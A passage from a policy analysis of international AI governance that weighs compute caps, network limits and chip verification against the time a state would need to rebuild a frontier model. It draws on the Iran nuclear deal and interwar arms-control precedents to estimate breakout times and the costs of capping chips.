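The 95 percent standard reflects Clymer's assumption that a state might hide about 5 percent of its chips anyway. If accounting errors are smaller than that, misusing declared chips adds little to what the hidden chips already provide. The assumption is plausible because Koopmanschap and Barten report that hundreds of thousands to millions of AI chips have no publicly known owner. The recomputation prototypes Clymer knew of left about 1 percent of output unexplained, 100 times the allowed amount. He guessed that developers would need at least a year to find new algorithms that worked under any one of the three standards, though powerful AI systems might find them sooner.

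In a later note, after more thought and discussion, he considered it feasible to develop these measures at short notice and expected prototypes of some within months. He named memory checks and recomputation as probably workable. The note is a forecast rather than a test result, but it removes much of the pessimism of his original argument.

In *Verification for International AI Governance*, Harack, Trager and colleagues judge that rules on data-center computing can't be verified today but could be after five years of serious effort. Koopmanschap and Barten are more confident about sites that inspectors already control, because governments can shut a site down if every other check fails. Their study doesn't consider legal and political obstacles, and a shutdown would face many of both.

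### After the inspectors leave

All these measures work best while inspectors have access. If a state expels them, the taps and recomputation immediately stop being useful, and the operator can remove the bandwidth limits. Scher and Thiergart point out that network limits are easier to accept because a government knows it can reverse them, but that this also makes them easy to abandon. Nobody has published measurements of how long refitting takes, so the delays in the table are judgments.

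| Measure | Works with existing chips? | Delay after inspectors leave |
|---|---|---|
| Bandwidth limit in software | Yes | Hours |
| Network device with a slow setting | Yes | Hours to days |
| Removal of fast cables and switches | Yes | About a week if the parts are nearby, or around three months if the state must order them |
| Taps, recomputation and capacity accounting | Mostly; copper links need new parts | None |
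| Fixed set built into chips | No | Possibly a year or more, if the state has to replace the chips |
| Expiring licenses | Some chips | Chips stop at expiry unless the state can renew or bypass the licenses |

The one-week figure assumes that technicians at the example site take six minutes to reconnect each of the 24,576 chips. Fifty people working eight hours a day would finish in about six days, and crews at other sites could work at the same time. Testing the network would take longer. If governments had destroyed the switches or stored them abroad, the state would have to buy and install new ones, as in the 12-week conversion assumed for the central open rebuild.

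Removing the networking equipment would most delay a state whose data centers are already well prepared. Conversion would take 12 weeks instead of two, so the fastest open rebuild would take about 20 weeks instead of 10. The central estimate would stay at 36 weeks because it already includes time for a new network. Limits built into chips could add more time, but Scher and Thiergart doubt they would survive years of open tampering.

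The limits may be more valuable for the warning they give during a covert conversion. On the fast schedule described earlier, governments did not settle on a response until a week after the model was complete. If inspectors saw the operator replacing network equipment in week 1, the investigation and decision would end in week 8. The model would then be two weeks from completion, or 12 weeks if the operator also had to order a new network. Ordinary repairs would cause some false alarms, but an inspector at the site could quickly check where the new cables led.

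## Caps on civilian compute

A compute cap limits how much AI computing capacity a site, owner or country may hold. After an agreement fails, the effect of a cap can last longer than that of limits on networks and chip licenses, because a state that wants more chips has to make or buy them. The other limits leave the chips in place, so a state that expels the inspectors may need only weeks or months to undo most of those limits. The Chemical Weapons Convention doesn't cap ordinary chemical capacity, and few proposed AI agreements would cap chips.

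### What governments could cap

Seven of the eight proposals that Koopmanschap and Barten compare include a registry of chip locations, two include limits on chip production, and one would move chips into monitored sites. None of the policies they list caps a country's total stock of chips.

The proposal to move chips is in the draft agreement by Scher and colleagues, which adapts *A Tentative Draft of a Treaty, with Annotations*. Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares published that earlier draft on the website of their 2025 book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*. Both drafts require owners to place clusters above 16 H100-equivalents in declared facilities. This threshold is twice the amount that the book calls clearly safe. Owners must also give 14 days' notice before moving chips, and broken chips count as working until inspectors certify their destruction.

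The drafts differ mainly in who decides. Yudkowsky and Soares would create an international agency with a 15-member council that usually votes by majority. The council could order a violator to give up AI hardware, in effect imposing a cap as a penalty. Scher and colleagues would require the United States and China to agree.

*Toward a Global Regime for Compute Governance* (Al Ramiah, Koopmanschap and colleagues, 2025) proposes production quotas as one part of a system for pausing large training runs. Scher and colleagues make such quotas optional. Their council could limit annual chip production to what is needed to replace old chips and modestly expand approved uses.

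| Design | Who proposes it | What it leaves for inference |
|---|---|---|
| Limit on each unmonitored site | Yudkowsky and Soares; Scher and colleagues | All existing chips, if larger clusters are in declared sites |
| Consolidation into monitored sites | The same two drafts | All existing chips; small owners may have to use theirs remotely |
| Cap on each owner | A September 2026 proposal based on breakout time | Depends on the number of owners |
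| Cap on each country | None of the eight proposals | Only the permitted stock, plus chips that can't train |
| Production quota | Al Ramiah and colleagues; optional for Scher and colleagues | Existing chips and a limited number of new ones |
| Production ban | A fallback for Scher and colleagues if tracking fails | Existing chips until they wear out |

Caps on sites and owners would do little to stop a government. If no American company could hold more than 400,000 H100-equivalents, 29 companies could still hold all the chips in the country, and the US government could order them to work together. A state could also link several small sites with low-communication training. These caps are better suited to stopping a single company from breaking the rules.

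Consolidation doesn't reduce the number of chips either, and might speed up a rebuild by putting them in larger groups. But inspectors would have fewer places to watch, and Koopmanschap and Barten point out that an operator can cut the power to a whole facility from one point. Only a cap on each country, or a long halt in production, directly limits how many chips a government could convert.

### From a target time to a cap

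The formula for computing time also gives the size of a national cap. Governments choose how long a rebuild should take and solve for the number of chips:

cap = m × (1 − w) × training FLOP / (a × target time × peak speed × utilization × multi-site efficiency)

As before, m allows for research, w for saved weights and a for better algorithms. The reference run takes 5 × 10^26 FLOP. If the final run alone must last a year (3.16 × 10^7 seconds), with one site, no saved weights and no better algorithms, the cap is:

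5 × 10^26 / (3.16 × 10^7 × 10^15 × 0.40) ≈ 40,000 H100-equivalents

The same calculation gives 400,000 with a tenfold allowance for research. Both caps are tiny compared with the installed stock at the end of 2025.

| Chips operating at the end of 2025 | Cap of 40,000 as a share | Cap of 400,000 as a share |
|---|---|---|
| World: 16 million | 0.25% | 2.5% |
| United States: 11.5 million | 0.35% | 3.5% |
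| China: 1.6 million | 2.5% | 25% |

Huawei's data center at Horinger has twice as many chips as the smaller cap allows for all of China. SpaceX's Colossus 2 has almost three times the larger cap. If the stock grew as expected during 2026, the shares at the end of the year would be less than half those in the table.

The cap applies only to convertible chips, so a country could keep any number of chips that can't train models. Scher and Thiergart suggest using firmware, better chip security and operating licenses to make existing chips inference-only. They add that chips designed for efficient inference might still need changes to make them bad enough at training. Reinforcement learning weakens the exception for inference-only chips, because they can still generate the attempts a model learns from.

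A capped country could still provide a lot of basic AI service. At 5 percent utilization, 400,000 H100s could run a model with 70 billion parameters at about 140 million tokens per second. That is roughly 36,000 tokens a day for every American, enough for many ordinary questions. With 40,000 chips, each person would get about 3,600. A model that used a trillion parameters for every token would provide only about one-fourteenth as many tokens. A programming agent can use millions of tokens on a single long task.

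The year in the calculation covers only chip time. The central open rebuild also had 26 weeks of other steps and a smaller research allowance (m = 5). With 400,000 chips, experiments and the final run would take another 26 weeks, so the whole rebuild would take a year. In the fast case, with an experienced team and already well-connected clusters, the rebuild would take about 16 weeks under the same cap. A cap based on the slow team's needs would therefore protect much less against the fast one.

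### Why the number wouldn't stay right

| Change from the reference case | Cap if the final run takes a year | Cap with tenfold research |
|---|---|---|
| None | 40,000 | 400,000 |
| Run five times as large | 200,000 | 2 million |
| Algorithms three times as efficient | 13,000 | 130,000 |
| Algorithms nine times as efficient | 4,400 | 44,000 |
| Saved weights that replace 90 percent of the work | 4,000 | 40,000 |
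| Two-year target | 20,000 | 200,000 |

If the frontier advances before governments agree on a limit, a state needs a larger training run to rebuild it, so the formula allows more chips. Relaxing the cap for this reason would be perverse if the new frontier is also closer to superintelligence. The formula measures how long it takes to repeat a known model, but a government worried about the next model might want a tighter cap.

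As algorithms improve, a cap has to fall to hold a country to the same capability. At the recent pace of threefold a year, a cap of 400,000 would have to fall below 10,000 in about three and a half years. At the 50 percent a year that Rahman assumes under the draft agreement, this would take nine years. Koopmanschap and Barten say satellites may start to miss sites at about 10,000. Once the cap has to fall that far, one hidden site could do as much as the original cap allowed a whole country.

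Al Ramiah and colleagues suggest that a panel of experts regularly revise compute thresholds. The panel would lower a threshold when a new model reached a given level of performance with less computation than before. Under a strict training limit, though, the panel would see few new models, so it would have to rely on small permitted runs and leave a margin for methods untried at scale.

### Production and chip aging

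A national cap wouldn't hold for long if chip factories kept running normally. At Epoch AI's growth rate, chip designers would sell roughly 30 million H100-equivalents in 2026, or about 580,000 a week. One week's output could more than double the stock of a country capped at 400,000, although installing the chips would take longer.

Chip production is easier to control than old chips. Koopmanschap and Barten note that TSMC in Taiwan makes almost all advanced logic chips, three companies make the fast memory, and only the Dutch company ASML makes the most advanced lithography machines. They think no country could currently build a secret factory for frontier AI chips. Scher and colleagues would control factory equipment more strictly than finished chips, because a chip usually has a useful life of only a few years, while a factory can keep producing new ones long after a country has left the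 agreement.

Halting chip production without capping civilian compute would work very slowly. If a fifth of American chips wore out each year, an illustrative rate, the stock would take about 15 years to fall from 11.5 million to 400,000. If algorithms also improved by 50 percent a year, the remaining chips could do 20 percent more training each year (0.8 × 1.5 = 1.2). Without strict limits on research, a production halt may not lengthen a rebuild at all.

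At the same rate of wear, a country at the 400,000-chip cap would need to replace 80,000 chips a year. That is about one day of world production at the 2026 pace, so enforcing such caps everywhere would shut down most of the AI chip industry.

### How the Iran deal arrived at a year

The clearest precedent for setting limits by time is the nuclear deal that Iran made in 2015 with the United States, five other powers and the European Union. Before the deal, American officials thought Iran could make enough weapons-grade uranium for one bomb in two or three months, and they wanted to extend that time to at least a year.

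For ten years, the nuclear deal limited Iran to enriching uranium with 5,060 first-generation centrifuges. Iran had about 19,000 installed before the deal, and roughly half were running. For 15 years, it could keep no more than 300 kilograms of uranium hexafluoride, enriched to at most 3.67 percent, down from around ten tonnes of low-enriched material.

A simplified calculation shows how these limits add up to a year. Engineers measure enrichment effort in separative work units.

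1. One bomb takes about 28 kilograms of uranium enriched to 90 percent.
2. Making this from natural uranium takes about 5,400 units of work.
3. The permitted low-enriched stock would supply about a quarter of the material with much less work, which lowers the total to about 4,400.
4. If each centrifuge does 0.9 units of work a year, 5,060 of them do about 4,550.
5. 4,400 / 4,550 is just under one year.

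The Iran nuclear deal had to limit uranium as well as centrifuges, because most of the work of enrichment is done by the time uranium reaches 3.67 percent. With its pre-deal stockpile, Iran could have made the material for a bomb in about four months using only the 5,060 centrifuges the deal allowed.

Saved model weights give a state a similar head start, which a limit on chips alone does not remove. If the weights replace 90 percent of the work, a country with 400,000 chips needs about five weeks of chip time instead of a year.

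### The September 2026 proposal

A proposal published in September 2026, before the Trump-Xi summit, would apply this method to AI by setting limits that keep even a skilled, well-funded team two to three years away from dangerous capabilities. The author defines these as AI that can fully automate its own improvement or help people carry out biological attacks. The target is long because the estimate could easily be wrong, and the author wants at least one year even if the real time is much shorter than planned.

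Governments could adjust both how many chips an owner may hold and how capable a model anyone may keep. Allowing more capable models would require a tighter limit on chips. If someone leaked a more efficient training method, governments might order companies to destroy the weights of their best models. The author's gut instinct is that companies should already destroy the weights of at least GPT-6 and Anthropic's Mythos and Fable 5.1.

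The idea has an advantage over a fixed FLOP threshold because it makes governments say how much warning they want and how each rule contributes to it. But the analogy with Iran has several problems.

Nobody knows how much computation it would take to produce AI that can improve itself without human help, whereas physicists know how much uranium a bomb takes. The training FLOP in the cap formula is therefore unknown, and a two-year target could lead to very different caps depending on whose forecast governments accept.

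A chip can do more useful training each year if algorithms improve, whereas a centrifuge does about the same amount of work in its second year as in its first. AI systems already speed up some of the research that improves algorithms. The proposal therefore calls for limits that governments can tighten quickly, but the parties would have to agree on each change, possibly during a crisis.

Verification is also harder for model weights than for enriched uranium. Iran shipped nearly all of its enriched uranium to Russia, which put the material out of Iran's reach. A company can delete its weights in front of inspectors and still keep a copy on a few hidden disks. Published weights would remain available to everyone, including a state that had destroyed all of its own.

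The two cases also differ in how much time is left to respond. The one-year estimate covered only uranium production, and Iran would have needed more time to build a bomb, whereas a finished AI model can start running on the chips that trained it. The Iran deal also restricted a country without nuclear weapons on behalf of much stronger countries, while an AI deal would require the two strongest countries to accept restrictions from each other.

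The limits on Iran were easy to reverse because Iran had stored most of its spare centrifuges under seal rather than destroying them. The United States left the deal in 2018, Iran started to exceed the limits in 2019, and within a few years the estimated breakout time had fallen to weeks. The author argues that politics caused the collapse, not the method of setting limits. That seems right, but an AI agreement would face political changes too, so governments should care whether surplus chips are stored or destroyed.

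### Two attempts to control civilian industry in 1922

After the First World War, the Allies banned Germany from having an air force. When they allowed it to build civil aircraft again in 1922, they limited the planes' performance to make them unsuitable for military use. The limits included a top speed of about 170 kilometers per hour, a ceiling of 4,000 meters and a load of 600 kilograms. German manufacturers moved some work abroad. Junkers built aircraft near Moscow, and Dornier built large flying boats in Italy. The Allies dropped the limits in 1926.

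AI companies could similarly try to rent or build clusters in countries with looser rules. A national cap would therefore have to include chips that a country's companies control abroad. The aircraft rules also failed to stop German engineers, who could work on better planes abroad, from gaining experience.

The 1922 Washington Naval Treaty did not limit the number of merchant ships, but it banned owners from preparing them to carry weapons in peacetime, except by strengthening decks for guns of up to six inches. An equivalent AI rule would let companies run any number of inference chips but ban them from keeping a training network installed or stored nearby.

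Such a rule costs much less than a cap, but it gives less protection. Once a converted inference cluster has a good network, it can train about as well as a purpose-built site with the same chips. Converted ships were more limited. Britain armed about fifty passenger liners in the Second World War, many of them within weeks, and they could patrol and protect convoys but were no match for a real warship.

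### What a cap would cost

The larger cap would take about 11.1 million H100-equivalents away from American users, based on the stock at the end of 2025. Renting that much compute would cost about $190 billion a year at Epoch AI's 2024 price of $1.95 per chip-hour. China would lose 1.2 million H100-equivalents, worth about $20 billion a year.

These figures are order-of-magnitude estimates. A training limit would already end some of the research that uses these chips, so the cap would cause only part of the loss. But AI services sell for more than the rent of the chips. At Amodei's estimated ratio of three to one, $190 billion of inference capacity would support $570 billion in sales, although prices would probably fall if all those chips moved to inference. A cap would instead raise prices, and users with the least money would lose access first.

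Owners would also lose their investment. Scher and colleagues put the price of 16 H100s at about $500,000 in 2025, or $31,000 each. Epoch AI's plan for 23 linked data centers implies only about $16,000 per H100-equivalent for newer servers. At those prices, the surplus American hardware would have cost $180 billion to $350 billion new, excluding buildings. The government might have to pay owners much of the hardware's current value. Scher and colleagues note that the U.S. Constitution lets the government take private property for public use if it compensates the owners.

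Chip companies would also lose most of their future sales. The 30 million H100-equivalents expected for 2026 would bring in about $480 billion if sold as finished servers at $16,000 each. Scher and colleagues don't think the longer breakout time from shutting off all AI chips is clearly worth losses this large.

### Who would accept unequal caps?

Capping each country at 400,000 chips would require the United States to give up 97 percent of its chips and China 75 percent. It would also end an American lead of about seven to one. The US government would probably object to losing that lead even if it wanted a training limit.

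If the two countries divided the same total of 800,000 in proportion to their current stocks, the United States would get about 700,000 and China 100,000. With the tenfold research allowance, a rebuild would take about seven months of chip time in the United States and four years in China. China would therefore have little reason to sign. The Washington Naval Treaty set a 5:5:3 ratio of capital ships for Britain, the United States and Japan, and resentment of the lower share helped persuade Japan to leave the treaty system in the 1930s.

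*The Framework Transfers, the Leverage Doesn't*, published by the Australian Institute of International Affairs, asks whether Beijing would pause while American companies led, and whether Washington would accept a freeze it couldn't verify. A cap makes both questions harder to answer. Alliances also complicate dividing the cap among countries, since 30 allies with 400,000 chips each could pool 12 million.

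Hidden chips matter more when the cap is smaller. The high guess given earlier for chips that escape monitoring was half a million H100-equivalents. That many would add only 4 percent to the American stock at the end of 2025, but would more than double a stock of 400,000. At a cap of 40,000, a cheater could have over 13 times as many chips as an honest rival. Scher and colleagues are unsure whether inspectors could find sites with 1,000 chips, and think finding sites with fewer than 100 may be quite difficult.

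### The case for leaving the industry intact

A large civilian industry on both sides might itself discourage cheating. In 1962, the economist Thomas Schelling made a similar argument about total disarmament. Countries without weapons could still make them, so a country that started to rearm would have to expect its rivals to do the same and might gain nothing.

For AI, this argument has some force. If each side can convert a million chips, 100,000 hidden ones give a cheater little advantage. If both sides have destroyed most of their chips, the same 100,000 could decide who rebuilds first. A capped country would also find it harder to answer a violation. But an intact industry can deter cheating only under certain conditions:

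- The victim discovers the violation early.
- Both sides can rebuild at about the same speed.
- A lead of a few weeks or months isn't decisive.
- The victim's data centers survive any attempt at sabotage.
- Governments can tell a real violation from a false alarm before they respond.

The two countries don't currently meet the condition of equal speed. If each used half of its chips in the central open case, the United States would need about 28 weeks to rebuild and China 39. The United States could respond quickly to a Chinese violation, but China would fall further behind after an American one. Equal caps could correct this, and setting them fairly high, perhaps at a million chips each, could limit the advantage either country would gain from hidden chips. Caps at that level would serve mainly to balance the two countries, since they would slow a rebuild very little.

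Schelling later stressed the dangers of being ready to rebuild. *A world without nuclear weapons?* (Schelling, 2009) questioned the renewed movement for nuclear disarmament. In a summary that First Things (2009) quoted, he predicted that about a dozen countries would keep "hair-trigger mobilization plans" to rebuild their weapons and would prepare to attack one another's nuclear facilities. Whoever got the first few weapons could then threaten or attack the rest.

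The Center for Arms Control and Non-Proliferation replied that he relied too heavily on the idea that a state with a few nuclear weapons could rule a world where no one else had any. The equivalent disagreement about AI is harder to settle. A state that rebuilt the last frontier model a month before its rival would probably gain little, unless that model could quickly produce a far stronger one. In that case, a month might be enough to make retaliation useless.

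Preparing to answer a violation can also look like preparing to commit one. *The worst military confrontation is one in which each side thinks it* (2026) includes a passage from Schelling's book *Arms and Influence* about how railroads and army reserves made mobilization in 1914 hard and dangerous to stop. An AI company that readied its training clusters after a false alarm could cause a similar panic. Its rival would see the cancelled contracts and new cables, and might start its own rebuild.

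Clear rules might reduce this danger. Michael O'Hanlon of Brookings (2012) argued that a treaty abolishing nuclear weapons should set out how major powers may rearm if someone violates it. An AI agreement could allow a party to restart training only after inspectors confirm a violation, and only up to the violator's level. The parties would still have to trust the inspectors to decide in time.

### Caps or monitoring alone?

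Some proposals would control chips without limiting their number. *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* (2025) outlines a Secure Chips Agreement that would start by giving every advanced chip a unique ID and a registry entry, then add records of each change of custody and security features in the chips. Members couldn't use the chips for excessively risky training runs, and countries that stayed out would lose access to the best chips.

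The next table compares caps with monitoring alone for an open rebuild after the inspectors have left. It uses the same schedules as before, changes only chip time and conversion, and assumes the state gets no new chips during the rebuild.

| Measure in force before the rebuild | Central case | Fast case |
|---|---|---|
| Monitoring alone, one million chips used | 36 weeks | 10 weeks |
| Monitoring, with training networks removed | 36 weeks | 20 weeks |
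| National cap of 400,000 | 52 weeks | 16 weeks |
| Cap of 400,000, with training networks removed | 52 weeks | 26 weeks |
| National cap of 40,000 | 5.5 years | 2.1 years |

In the fast case, removing the networks adds ten weeks and the 400,000 cap adds six. Removing networks is also far cheaper, because commercial inference can continue. The cap has more effect in the central case, where the state has to install a new network anyway and a less experienced team needs more chip time for experiments.

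Only the 40,000 cap adds years in both cases. It would also leave the United States with about one in 290 of the chips it had at the end of 2025 and make any failure to find hidden chips far more dangerous. Governments would have good reason to consider it only if they thought that a rebuilt model could quickly lead to superintelligence and that inspections were likely to end without much warning.
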